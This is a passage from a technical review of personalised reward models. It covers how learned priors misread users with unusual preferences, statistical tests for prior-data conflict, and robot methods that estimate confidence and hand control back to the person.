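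Barreto and colleagues also ran a test closer to Ruth's situation. Each of several existing reward models in turn stood in for the new user, while the others supplied the training data. They kept only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority. After 50 examples, their method matched or beat a shared model in most cases. None of the models that supplied training data had quite the same preferences as the new one, although reward models trained on many people's feedback tend to agree more than individuals do.

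### One dissenter among eight

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports accuracy separately for each user. Dong, Hu and colleagues used an earlier version of Personal-LLM in which eight reward models each played one user. To find minority users, they took a majority vote on every pair and checked how often each user agreed with it. User 8 agreed only 33% of the time, while the other users agreed up to 93% of the time.

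| Method | Average of all eight users | User 8 | Lowest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 72% | 35% | 58% |
| VPL | 72% | 35% | 58% |
| GPO | 72% | 81% | 46% |
| Learned user embeddings | 84% | 57% | 83% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 81% | 71% | 73% |

The shared model's accuracy for user 8 was almost the same as the majority vote's, as expected from a model that predicts the majority's choice. To the nearest percentage point, VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's for all eight users, so VPL apparently learned nothing about them as individuals.

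GPO had the same average as VPL but made poor predictions for different users. It scored 81% for user 8 but below 50% for two others. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that GPO scored 34% on their Personal-LLM minority. The amount of data may be one reason for the difference. Dong and colleagues had 333,000 samples for eight users, while Zhao and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs from 100 users. The populations and base models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

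Embeddings performed better on average because users with similar tastes benefited from each other's data. User 8 had no similar users whose data could help and did better with a separate model. But that model needed thousands of labels, which a new user will not provide.

Dong and colleagues also tested newcomers to Personal-LLM. With 30 pairs from each newcomer, GPO was 83% accurate, compared with 74% for the shared model. Fine-tuning the shared model on the same 30 pairs lowered its accuracy to 71%. These figures are averages, so we can't tell from them whether a newcomer like user 8 would have gained or lost.

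### How averages hide misread users

A reward model can have a high average score without any personalisation, so a developer who sees only the average might wrongly conclude that the model has learned what each user wants. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user still predicted 70–75% of choices correctly, because personal wishes overlap with what almost everyone wants, such as a clear structure. A model given the user's actual criteria scored 98–99%.

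Splitting the results by pair can expose the problem even when we don't know which users are unusual. *CoPL* separates controversial pairs, on which users disagree, from the rest. Most competing methods did poorly on the controversial pairs, which suggests that they had learned only what users have in common.

But some evidence suggests that small groups of users are not misread much more often than large ones. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) grouped users by inferred persona and reported accuracy of 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every sample did. If accuracy had been much worse for small groups, the first figure would have been clearly lower. However, the groups were based on descriptions that the model wrote after reading each user's history. If it misread an unusual user as a typical one, it would put that user in a group of typical users, and the comparison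 would not show the error.

### What studies with real people show

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with 50 people recruited online, evenly split by gender and continent. Each person chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and FSPO used those choices to write personalised answers to 11 more questions. Participants preferred its answers to those of an unpersonalised model 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same synthetic data 72% of the time.

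These results show that a model trained on simulated users can help real newcomers on average, but not how the benefit was distributed. A win rate of 70% could mean that everyone preferred the personalised answers 70% of the time, or that four fifths of the participants preferred them 80% of the time and the rest only 30%. Eleven questions each are too few to identify which participants generally preferred the unpersonalised answers, because even if everyone's true rate were 70%, about four of the 50 would favour the unpersonalised model on most of their questions by chance.

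The study would also have had trouble detecting a preference like Ruth's. To keep the comparison fair, Singh and colleagues told the unpersonalised model to match FSPO's average length of about 250 words and kept the formatting the same, so a participant who wanted short answers had little opportunity to show it.

The training data may also have narrowed the reward prior. When simulated users disagreed too much, the researchers regenerated the data, because overlap between users helps the model transfer what it learns. This makes strong dissenters rarer in training. Another step worked against stereotypes. If a persona's description did not settle a choice, a language model picked an answer at random and added a matching preference to the description.

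On held-out PRISM users, FSPO predicted 82.8% of choices correctly, compared with 61.7% for a method without personalisation. That is a gain of 21 points, whereas Meta Reward Modeling gained about one point on the same dataset. Differences in how the two teams built pairs from the ratings might explain some of the gap. Neither result includes a breakdown by how common a person's preferences are. *PRISM-X* brought PRISM participants back to compare chatbots, including one personalised to their earlier feedback. That model looked up each person by a stored ID, so these were known users.

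Dong and colleagues included five real people in their comparison, the most prolific annotators of Reddit summaries. Each agreed with the majority vote on 81–87% of pairs, so none was a minority user. With the most training data, embeddings reached 68%, the shared model 64% and GPO 59%. Personalisation could help these people only a little, and the results don't show how well the methods work for someone who usually disagrees with the majority.

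The share of real users whose preferences run directly against the average is also uncertain. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates individual tastes from votes on Arena, where people compare answers from different chatbots. One version of its statistical model estimates that 10% of users prefer answers judged less accurate. A version that rules out such preferences fits the votes equally well, so these users may just not care about accuracy. Another version, which divides answers into three levels of accuracy, implies that 22% of users prefer low accuracy to medium. But it assumes that tastes follow a bell curve, so it will always assign this preference to some users, even if no one has it.

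## How can one test whether a user's feedback conflicts with the prior?

A reward model with a learned prior can predict the likely range of a new user's feedback before she gives any. If Ruth's feedback falls far outside that range, either she is an unusual user or some assumption in the model is wrong. Statisticians have developed tests of this kind since 1980, and the calculation for Ruth's ratings fits on one line.

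### The prior predictive distribution

The prior predictive distribution is the distribution of feedback from a user about whom the model knows nothing yet. To simulate it, draw a preference w from the prior and then draw feedback D from a person with that preference. In symbols,

m(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

This is also the denominator of Bayes' rule.

In the rating example, earlier users' preferences have a mean m of 2 and a variance τ² of 0.25, and the average of n ratings has a sampling variance σ²/n of 4/n. The two variances add up, so the average from an unknown user follows a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 0.25 + 4/n. The p-value is the probability that a user drawn from the prior would give an average at least as far from 2 as Ruth's average y:

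p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|y − m| / √(τ² + σ²/n))]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) derives this formula. It divides by the combined standard deviation instead of the prior's own because a noisy average can land far from the prior mean by chance.

The estimates and p-values below assume that Ruth's ratings average exactly −1. The last column gives the probability that p falls below 0.05 when the ratings vary by chance.

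| Ratings | Estimate | p-value | Chance of detection at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.15 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.05 | 52% |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.007 | 79% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 97% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 99.9% |

After four ratings, the model still predicts that Ruth likes detail, but fewer than one in a hundred users drawn from the prior would have given an average this far from 2. Four ratings can be too few to change the estimate and still enough to show a conflict, because Bayes' rule only compares the possible preferences with each other. The prior makes −1 so improbable that an unlucky set of ratings remains the better explanation. The p-value instead measures how unlikely an average this extreme is under the prior.

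### Why the check uses only the average

The statistician George Box proposed the original version of this test in 1980. It uses the entire data set and calculates the probability, under the prior predictive distribution, of data with a density no higher than that of the observed data. A low probability may mean that the prior or the choice model is wrong, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

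Suppose Ruth's four ratings are all −1. Box's test gives p = 0.13 and does not detect a conflict, because the ratings agree with each other unusually well, which offsets their distance from 2, the average the prior predicts. Another user's ratings of −1.5, −1.5, 5.5 and 5.5 average 2, but Box's test gives p = 0.016 because they are so scattered. The test using only the average gives p = 0.007 for Ruth and p = 1 for the other user.

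Evans and Moshonov instead apply Box's test to a minimal sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the data that determines the likelihood of every possible preference, up to a constant factor, and contains no other information. For ratings with a known noise level, the average is such a summary. They prove that, given this summary, the rest of the data has the same distribution under every prior. The scatter of the four ratings around their average therefore contains no information about whether the prior is right. Evans and Jang (2011), in *A limit result for the prior predictive*, give an example in which Box's probability is unsuitable for checking a prior.

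The same argument splits a Bayesian analysis into three parts. The data given the summary are for checking the choice model, the summary's prior predictive distribution is for checking the prior, and the posterior distribution is for estimating the preference. Evans and Moshonov recommend checking the choice model first, because a conflict with the prior means little if no preference could explain the feedback. The blog post *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model* makes a similar point in its title, that ratings can contradict a prior only through an assumption about how preferences produce ratings.

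The test should also hold fixed any features of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown preference, which statisticians call ancillary. In one of Evans and Moshonov's examples, a measurement is made with one of two instruments, chosen at random. If the less accurate instrument was used, the result should be compared only with other results from that instrument. The pairs a system shows to a user are also ancillary if the system chose them without regard to that user's taste, so Ruth's answers should be compared with what other users would say about the same pairs.

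### How far the model's beliefs moved

With thousands of reward parameters, a minimal sufficient statistic can be hard to find or work with. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, instead measure how far the feedback moved the model's beliefs. Their main statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior,

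KL(D) = ∫ p(w | D) × log [p(w | D) / p(w)] dw

and the p-value is the probability that feedback from the prior predictive distribution would produce a divergence at least this large.

Ruth's four ratings produce a KL of 0.73. The average for users drawn from the prior is 0.11, and a user whose ratings averaged exactly 2 would have a KL of 0.01. Her estimate moved from 2 to 1.4, which is an unusually large shift because four ratings rarely move an estimate by more than 0.45 under this prior. In this example, the KL depends only on the squared distance between the average rating and 2, so the p-value is again 0.007.

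In other models the two checks can differ. Evans and Moshonov's p-value depends on the scale of the summary, so replacing the average with its cube would change the result even though the information is the same. The KL check avoids this problem because it uses only the prior and the posterior. It also works for a single quantity, so a developer could measure only how far the feedback moved Ruth's predicted gap between detailed and concise answers.

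Nott and colleagues also derive what happens as feedback accumulates. The p-value approaches the probability that a user drawn from the prior has a preference at least as improbable as the true one:

P( g(w) / √I(w) ≤ g(w*) / √I(w*) )

Here g is the prior density, w* is the user's true preference, w is a random draw from the prior, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely feedback can determine a preference. In the rating example, I is the same everywhere, so the limit depends only on how far Ruth is from the mean of the bell curve. She is six standard deviations away, so the limit is about 2 in a billion.

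Ruth's p-value therefore keeps falling as she gives more ratings, even though the prior distorts her estimate less and less. The conflict is far more statistically significant after 134 ratings than after four, but by then the estimate is close to the truth. Evans and Moshonov therefore add a second step, which compares the conclusion under the prior with the conclusion under a flat one. If the difference is too small to matter in practice, one can ignore the conflict. For Ruth the difference is 2.4 points after four ratings and 0.3 after 134.

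### Checking one user against the others

Nott and colleagues extend their check to hierarchical models, which have one set of parameters for the population and another for each member. In the rating example, the population parameters are the mean and spread of earlier users' preferences, and Ruth's preference is a member's parameter. They use one p-value to test whether a member's parameter conflicts with the population, and another to test whether the population parameters conflict with the designer's assumptions about them.

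Nott and colleagues use the example of the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an English hospital that was the subject of a public inquiry into children's deaths after complex surgery. The data give the number of operations and deaths at 12 hospitals, and the model assumes that the hospitals' log odds of death follow a bell curve. They check each hospital against the distribution implied by the model. In one version, they estimate that distribution without the hospital's own data.

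Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) explain in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* that a test detects too few conflicts if the data being tested also helped to set the expectation. Suppose a developer estimates the prior from 20 people's true preferences, and Ruth is one of them. The other 19 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. Including Ruth lowers the mean to 1.85 and raises the variance to about 0.67, so the p-value for her four ratings rises from 0.007 to 0.027. A meta-learned reward model avoids this problem for new users, who were not in its training data, but not for the users it trained on.

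### How many flagged users are really unusual

The probability that Ruth is unusual depends on how common her preference is, so a p-value of 0.007 does not mean that probability is 99.3%. Suppose 1% of users share her preference and the other 99% follow the prior. If 10,000 users each give four ratings, the 5% test flags 79 of the 100 users like Ruth and 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 people. Only about 14% of the flagged users are like Ruth.

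A stricter threshold raises the share of flagged users who are like Ruth, but the test then misses more people like her. At the 1% level, 36% of flagged users are like Ruth, and the test detects 55% of the people like her. At the 0.1% level, 72% of flagged users are like her, and the test detects 25%. More feedback improves both figures. With 16 ratings at the 0.1% level, 90% of flagged users are like Ruth, and the test detects 91% of the people like her.

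The detection rate changes slightly if unusual users vary among themselves. Nott and colleagues calculate the power of their check by shifting the whole prior instead of fixing one true value. For a group of unusual users centred on −1 with the same spread as the majority, the 5% test would flag 77% of them after four ratings, compared with 79% if they were all at exactly −1.

The check can also help when the prior is correct. In the earlier population, where 1% of users want answers of type B, Bayes' rule still rates A as more likely if four of a user's first five answers favour B. But the prior predictive probability of four or more such answers is 1.4%, so the 5% test flags the user. The test flags 74% of B users, whereas Bayes' rule correctly classifies 33%. Just over half of the flagged users do want B. The test uses the same information as Bayes' rule but has a lower threshold for treating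 a user as a possible exception.

Developers can also test the prior itself by checking what share of all users are flagged. If people's preferences had a standard deviation of 1 instead of the 0.5 that the model assumes, the 5% test would flag about 12% of users after four ratings. That rate would give a developer reason to suspect that the prior was too narrow, even if the average error looked good.

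### Power-scaling

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a check that needs no simulated users. The check raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1 and measures how much the posterior changes. Setting α = 2 for the likelihood has the same effect as receiving every rating twice, while for a bell-curve prior it halves the variance. The table shows Ruth's estimate after four ratings.

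| | Halved (α = 0.5) | Unchanged | Doubled (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Ratings | 1.67 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

Strengthening the prior and strengthening the ratings move the estimate in opposite directions, as is typical when the two conflict. For a user whose ratings averaged 2, neither change would move the estimate.

In practice, Kallioinen and colleagues change α by only 1% and convert the result into a rate per doubling. This lets them reweight samples from the original posterior instead of fitting the model again. They measure the change with a distance between 0 and 1 and call the posterior sensitive if the rate reaches 0.05, which for a bell curve corresponds to moving the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their diagnostic rule has three main outcomes:

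- If the posterior is sensitive to the likelihood but not to the prior, the data dominate, and there is no problem.
- If it is sensitive to both, the prior and the data may conflict.
- If it is sensitive to the prior but much less so to the likelihood, the data are too weak to say much.

In one of their examples, a model predicts body fat from 13 measurements, with the same bell-curve prior on each measurement's weight. The check found a conflict only for wrist circumference, with a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrist circumference varies much less than waist circumference, so its weight had to be larger than the prior readily allowed. After the researchers scaled the priors to each measurement, the estimated weight went from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared. A reward model could have the same problem with a feature that varies little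 between answers, such as formality.

However, the rule can miss the users whom the prior overrides most completely. Suppose earlier users were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Ruth's estimate after four ratings would be 1.99. Doubling the weight of her ratings would move the estimate by only 0.15 posterior standard deviations, so the result under the rule would at best be a diagnosis of weak data. The prior predictive check would still give a p-value of 0.003. Kallioinen and colleagues saw the start of this pattern in a simulation. As they made the conflict worse, sensitivity to the likelihood eventually fell because the prior had begun to dominate.

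Power-scaling also tests only small changes of one kind. It can make a prior narrower or wider, but it cannot move the centre of a bell curve, so a "not sensitive" result does not rule out other problems. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against repeatedly adjusting a prior until the warnings stop.

The p-value and power-scaling work best together. The p-value is more useful early on, when the prior still dominates. With enough ratings, the posterior stops being sensitive to the prior, and power-scaling can show that the conflict no longer matters even though the p-value remains tiny.

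### A procedure for neural reward models

Nott and colleagues' check requires a posterior for the new user and for every simulated one, which takes too long if there are a thousand simulated users and each posterior takes minutes to compute. Chakraborty, Nott and Evans (2022), in *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference*, solve this for models where one can simulate data but not calculate its probability. They draw many parameter values from the prior, simulate a summary of the data for each, and fit one mixture of bell curves to all the pairs of parameter values and summaries. A short formula then uses that mixture to give an approximate posterior for any data set, so the KL for each simulated case takes almost no time to compute.

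Personalised reward models have a similar shortcut, because they are built to adapt quickly. The method could be carried over as follows:

1. Take the pairs that Ruth labelled.
2. Create a reference group, either by drawing users from the prior and simulating their labels on these pairs, or by using the real labels of earlier users whom the developer kept out of training.
3. Adapt the model to each reference user exactly as it adapts to Ruth, with the same number of labels.
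4. Calculate one number per user that measures how far the feedback departs from the model's expectations.
5. Rank Ruth among them. If k of the R reference users have a value at least as large as hers, the p-value is (k + 1)/(R + 1).

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are standard when the reference users come from the prior. Step 3 extends the method of Chakraborty and colleagues by adapting with a neural network instead of a fitted mixture. The more substantial changes are using held-out people as the reference group and, for models without an explicit posterior, choosing a new statistic in step 4. There appears to be no published test of the full procedure on a reward model.

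Related studies measure how well a model serves unfamiliar users. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* trained models on some of the simulated users in two control tasks and tested them on a user with a new kind of behaviour. After 30 queries, its methods predicted that user's preferences better than VPL did. Sun and colleagues point out that new users may have preferences outside the training population and propose adapting to them from examples. Neither study estimates the probability that a particular user's feedback conflicts with the prior.

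VPL's training already calculates the statistic in step 4, the KL between each user's curves and the prior. Step 5 would show whether Ruth's value is unusual. But Poddar and colleagues set the weight on the KL term to 0 in some of their language-model tests. The encoder can then place ordinary users far from the prior, so vectors drawn from the prior may not resemble real people. In that case, only held-out users are a sensible reference group.

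Fine-tuning methods produce a single set of weights instead of a posterior, so there is no KL to calculate. The distance the weights moved is not a useful substitute in Meta Reward Modeling, because one step of Adam moves them equally far for almost every user. A better measure would be the model's error on the user's labels before adaptation. In Ruth's original example, with five choices between detailed and concise answers, that error rises with each concise choice, so it ranks users in the same order as their number of concise choices.

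If Ruth is drawn from the same population as the held-out users, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, however crude the statistic or the adaptation, because the same errors affect everyone in the ranking. However, the test compares Ruth with the real population instead of the learned prior. If the prior is too narrow for many people, they will all have high values of the statistic, so none of them will look unusual.

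The number of held-out users limits how small the p-value can be. Cai and colleagues had 20 new users in their Reddit TLDR experiment, so ranking one of them against the other 19 gives a p-value of at least 1/20, or 0.05. With about 640 new PRISM users, the minimum is about 0.0016.

Another difficulty with PRISM is that participants wrote their own opening prompts, so they rarely labelled the same pairs. A developer could adapt the model to each held-out person and predict how they would label Ruth's pairs, but this would make the reference group too uniform. In the rating example, the standard deviation of users' estimated preferences after four ratings is only 0.22, compared with 0.5 for their true preferences. A test designed to flag 5% of ordinary users would then flag about 7%. If the prior is right, the developer can restore the missing spread by drawing each person's preference from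 their posterior instead of using the single best estimate.

### Conflicts that the check misses

A collapsed encoder gives every user the same curves, so the KL is the same for everybody and can't show that Ruth is unusual. Because the KL check is useless when a model ignores feedback completely, a developer should run the label-reversal test first. If the encoder has collapsed, the developer can still compute a statistic from the reward model, such as the number of Ruth's choices that contradict its predictions.

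A sufficiently wide prior cannot conflict with any data. If earlier users' preferences had a standard deviation of 3, Ruth's four ratings would give p = 0.34. Missing a conflict would do little harm in this case, because the data would get a weight of 0.9 and the estimate would be −0.7. Evans and Moshonov treat a prior as adding no information only if it cannot conflict with the data.

A more harmful failure is possible when a model has many parameters, because an overall check can miss a conflict in one of them. Suppose the model tracks ten independent tastes, each with the same prior and noise as in the rating example, and Ruth is unusual in only one. If the other nine show an ordinary amount of variation, the p-value for the overall KL rises from 0.007 to about 0.09. A separate check for each quantity of interest avoids this dilution, but testing ten tastes at the 5% level would flag about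 40% of ordinary users for at least one of them. *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021) offers a more targeted test, which embeds the prior in a larger family, for example one with an adjustable centre, and checks whether the data favour changing the prior in that way. Repeating the test with different families can help identify the kind of conflict.

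### Few labels, each with two possible values

Evans and Moshonov's check also works for yes-or-no data. In their example, the prior holds that the probability of success is most likely below one half. Nine successes in ten trials give a p-value of about 0.0001, while one success in ten gives 0.74. With fewer answers, the test has only a handful of possible p-values.

On the original scale, earlier users' reward gaps had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ruth chose the concise answer four times out of five. A user drawn from that prior would choose it exactly four times with probability 3.4% and all five times with probability 0.5%. The p-value is the sum, about 0.04, so a test at the 5% level flags Ruth, even though no set of five choices could have reversed the model's prediction. With her true gap of −1, she would choose at least four concise answers, and so be flagged, 59%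 of the time.

With two choices, the lowest possible p-value is 0.09, so the test can't flag anyone at the 5% level. With five choices, the p-value can't reach the 0.1% level, which limits how far a developer can reduce false alarms.

These calculations treat every pair as the same comparison between detail and concision, but in a real reward model each pair differs in many ways. If each response is represented by 4,096 numbers, each of the 32 possible patterns of answers to five pairs generally has its own likelihood, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the full list of answers. Under a very wide prior centred on indifference, if the pairs have little in common, all 32 patterns are about equally probable and none is surprising. A useful check needs a prior that connects the pairs, for example through a single preference about length that affects all five.

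Power-scaling has a related problem. When some weighting of the features explains every answer perfectly (complete separation), the likelihood alone doesn't limit how large the weights can be. Kallioinen and colleagues found this with 200 Swiss banknotes, half of them counterfeit, which six measurements could sort without error. Most of the weights were sensitive to the prior but not to the likelihood, which mainly indicated weak data. Five answers and 4,096 features almost always allow complete separation, so power-scaling would often indicate weak data for a new user too.

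### Approximate posteriors on unfamiliar feedback

Neural networks are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and a user whose feedback conflicts with the prior is likely to supply such inputs. Suppose a developer trains an encoder on 1,000 simulated users from the rating example, with four ratings each. About four of these users will have average ratings of −1 or lower, but they will be people who like detail and happened to give low ratings, and their true preferences will average about 1.3. The training data will almost certainly include no one whose true preference is −1.

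For such inputs, the encoder might return an ordinary user vector, giving a small KL that hides the conflict, or an extreme vector for no good reason. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, note that existing theory for neural estimates of posteriors and likelihoods covers only models whose assumptions are correct. Ranking Ruth among held-out users controls the false-alarm rate but cannot restore information the encoder has lost.

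One can avoid the encoder by drawing many user vectors from the prior, calculating the probability of Ruth's labels under each, and averaging. The average gives the prior predictive probability of her labels. Repeating the calculation for simulated labels on the same pairs shows whether hers are unusually improbable. The result still depends on the decoder, and careless answers can also make the probability low.

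Wang and colleagues replace the single prior with a class of priors containing every distribution whose shape fits between a lower and an upper curve. Each prior gives its own posterior, and the range of answers shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

For Ruth, let the upper curve be a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the lower one a bell curve with the same mean, standard deviation 0.5 and half its usual height. Under the original prior, her four ratings leave a 99.9% probability that she likes detail. Across the class, that probability ranges from about 41% to nearly 100%. For a user whose ratings average 2, it stays between 99.6% and 100%. Unlike the interval from a single bell-curve prior, this range widens when the ratings contradict the prior. The ratio of the areas under the two curves starts at 2, then rises to 6.1 after Ruth's ratings and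 falls to 1.6 after the other user's. Wang and colleagues use this ratio as a statistic to check for conflict with the whole class.

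## Is the user unusual, careless, or asking for something the model cannot represent?

Feedback like Ruth's can fail a conflict check because the person has a rare preference, answered carelessly, or wants something the reward model cannot represent. The p-value can be equally small in all three cases. More answers of the same kind can eventually teach the model a rare preference, but not one it cannot represent.

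### Three people with the same answers

Suppose three people each compare five pairs of answers, one detailed and one concise, and choose the concise answer four times. Ruth prefers concise answers. Ben clicks at random, which produces at least four concise choices 19% of the time. Nadia likes detail but listens to the answers through a screen reader, which handles tables badly, and four of the five detailed answers contain a table.

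The model can represent Ruth's correct value, −1, but the prior gives it very little probability. A model that measures only length has no correct value for Nadia. If detail adds 1 to her reward and a table subtracts 3, her reward gap is 1 when the detailed answer has no table and −2 when it has one. She therefore picks the detailed answer 73% of the time without a table and 12% of the time with one.

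If half of all detailed answers contain tables, the model's estimate for Nadia eventually settles at −0.30, whatever the prior was. It then predicts the concise answer every time and is right 57% of the time, while a model that could represent tables would be right 81%. After 1,000 answers, the 95% interval would be narrow, from about −0.43 to −0.18, even though the estimate is wrong for detailed answers both with and without tables.

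Real reward models capture far more than length. But if a method adjusts only the weights on a few shared reward functions, it still cannot represent a preference that no combination of those functions expresses.

### How an estimated error rate can hide a rare preference

Some people answer more carefully than others, so it seems sensible for a model to estimate each user's error rate along with their preference. However, the model can then attribute disagreement to the user's errors instead of their preference.

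In the earlier population, 99% of users want type A answers and 1% want type B. Suppose 10% of users choose at random, regardless of what they want, and the rest choose the type they want 80% of the time. A new user makes five choices and picks B every time.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, wants A | 89.1% | 4.5% |
| Careless, wants A | 9.9% | 48.6% |
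| Careful, wants B | 0.9% | 46.4% |
| Careless, wants B | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Without the careless group, five answers for B would put the probability of B at 91%. With it, the probability is 47%, so the model still predicts A for someone who has never chosen it. If 10% of people really are careless, that prediction is correct slightly more often than not. Including the group hurts careful B users, who need roughly 12 answers on average to outweigh the prior instead of 6, because random clicking explains their answers much better than a careful preference for A does.

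The same thing can happen with Ruth's four ratings. If the model doubled its estimate of their noise, from a standard deviation of 2 to 4, its estimate of her preference would move from 1.40 back to 1.82, and the conflict p-value would rise from 0.007 to 0.15. Her four ratings would count as much as one did before. If the ratings were close together, that much noise would be implausible, but scatter can't be measured this way when a user makes only a single choice between each pair.

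The problem is worst when the error rate can go above 50%. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) assumes that each pair has one true order and estimates how often each annotator flips it. A person who wants A and flips 80% of their answers produces the same data as one who wants B and flips 20%. We can't distinguish them, however many answers we collect to that question, and a model with only one true order has to treat anyone who prefers the opposite order as unreliable.

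Developers can also build this mistake into the choice model when they train on pooled feedback. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives an example in which one annotator loves iced coffee and the other prefers hot. A model fitted as if there were one annotator puts the preference near 50%, which describes neither person. Similarly, if 60% of people want A, 40% want B and everyone chooses what they want 80% of the time, 56% of all choices favour A. The figure would be the same if everyone wanted A but chose B by mistake 44% of the time.

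Knowing who gave each answer resolves this, because two answers from the same person would agree 68% of the time if tastes differ, but only 51% of the time if everyone wants A and errs that often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator (a broad class of methods that includes ordinary reward-model training) can reliably recover how much preferences vary between people, however large the dataset.

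### A confidence parameter for a robot arm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned the error rate into a warning signal. They wanted a robot to notice when none of the objectives it could represent would account for what a person was doing. Their choice model gives a movement x the probability

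P(x | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β × C(x, θ))

where θ is a list of weights on features of the task, such as distance from the table, and C is the cost of the movement under those weights. The confidence parameter β, which has nothing to do with the KL weight in VPL, says how closely people's movements follow the costs. At β = 0 all movements are equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always takes the cheapest one.

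Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it jointly with the objective's parameters, θ. If every θ fits best with a low β, the person looks erratic even under the best available objective, and the robot can flag this. Doubling θ and halving β leaves all probabilities unchanged, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1 to give β a consistent meaning.

To test this on demonstrations, the researchers asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's objectives combined three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. They compared 19 sets of weights with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally likely at the start. Because nobody can sum over every possible movement, they used 1,500 computer-generated movements as the alternatives.

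When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the robot's features, the probability spread over all 19 sets of weights and β was low.

The method failed when the researchers moved the starting position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Similarly, Nadia's dislike of tables looks like a dislike of length as long as the two occur together.

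A feature the robot did have, the cup's distance from the table, also caused problems. The mathematically best way to keep the cup close to the table is to lower it at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the correct weights became clear only when all 12 were combined.

Physical corrections need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while a person is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push u with u*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

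β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on human effort. Pushing straight down brings the cup closer to the table efficiently, so it gives a high β. A sideways push that lowers the cup only slightly gives a low β, which suggests the person had something else in mind. The researchers used corrections from 12 more people to measure which values of β occur when the robot's model includes the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The robot then scales each update by the probability that the correction concerned a feature in its model.

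Another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, such as the angle of the cup, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the target than a fixed β did (p = 0.001), because the robot changed fewer things that were already right. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning when β was estimated, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Estimating β helped the robot avoid learning something false, but the robot still could not learn the missing feature.

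Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their method may be that a robot can explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong objective, "thus confusing misspecification for slight noise". They expect this problem to get worse as models become more flexible, and they recommend collecting more input and making it more varied. Their method also cannot distinguish a missing objective from a mistaken choice model. A reward model with thousands of features can nearly always fit five choices perfectly, so a confidence parameter estimated this way would give no warning of misspecification.

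When confidence is low, the robot relies more on its prior, and at β = 0 the updated probabilities equal the prior. This is cautious if the prior is neutral, as it was in the demonstration experiments. But with a learned reward prior, ignoring feedback that looks erratic means treating the person as an average user.

### A robot that gives control back

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, have the robot reduce its help instead. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot infers the person's goal and helps to reach it. If the robot can't represent that goal, its help gets in the way.

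The usual approach is to help more as the probability of the most likely goal rises, but that probability only compares the known goals with each other. If a movement has a one-in-a-million chance under one goal and a one-in-a-billion chance under the only other goal, the robot gives the first goal a probability of 99.9%, although neither goal fits the movement. When Zurek and colleagues steered a simulated arm toward an unknown target, this probability quickly rose to 1 for a wrong goal, which would have left the person with no control.

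They estimate a separate β for each known goal instead. β falls as the person's path becomes more costly per unit of time relative to the best path for that goal. The person's share of control is 1 or 1/β, whichever is smaller, so the person has full control at any β up to 1, and the robot contributes three quarters of the movement at β = 4. If β is low for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations, learns a new cost function from them and adds that function to its list.

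Eleven people tested the system with a keyboard and a simulated robot arm, because the pandemic ruled out a physical one. With a known goal, the system performed about as well as an older method that helps more as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal. On two unknown tasks, reaching a new target and pouring from a cup, it required fewer key presses than the older method (p = 0.0005) and kept closer to the intended path (p = 0.005). At this stage, using the system was almost the same as having no help, because the robot mostly left the person in control.

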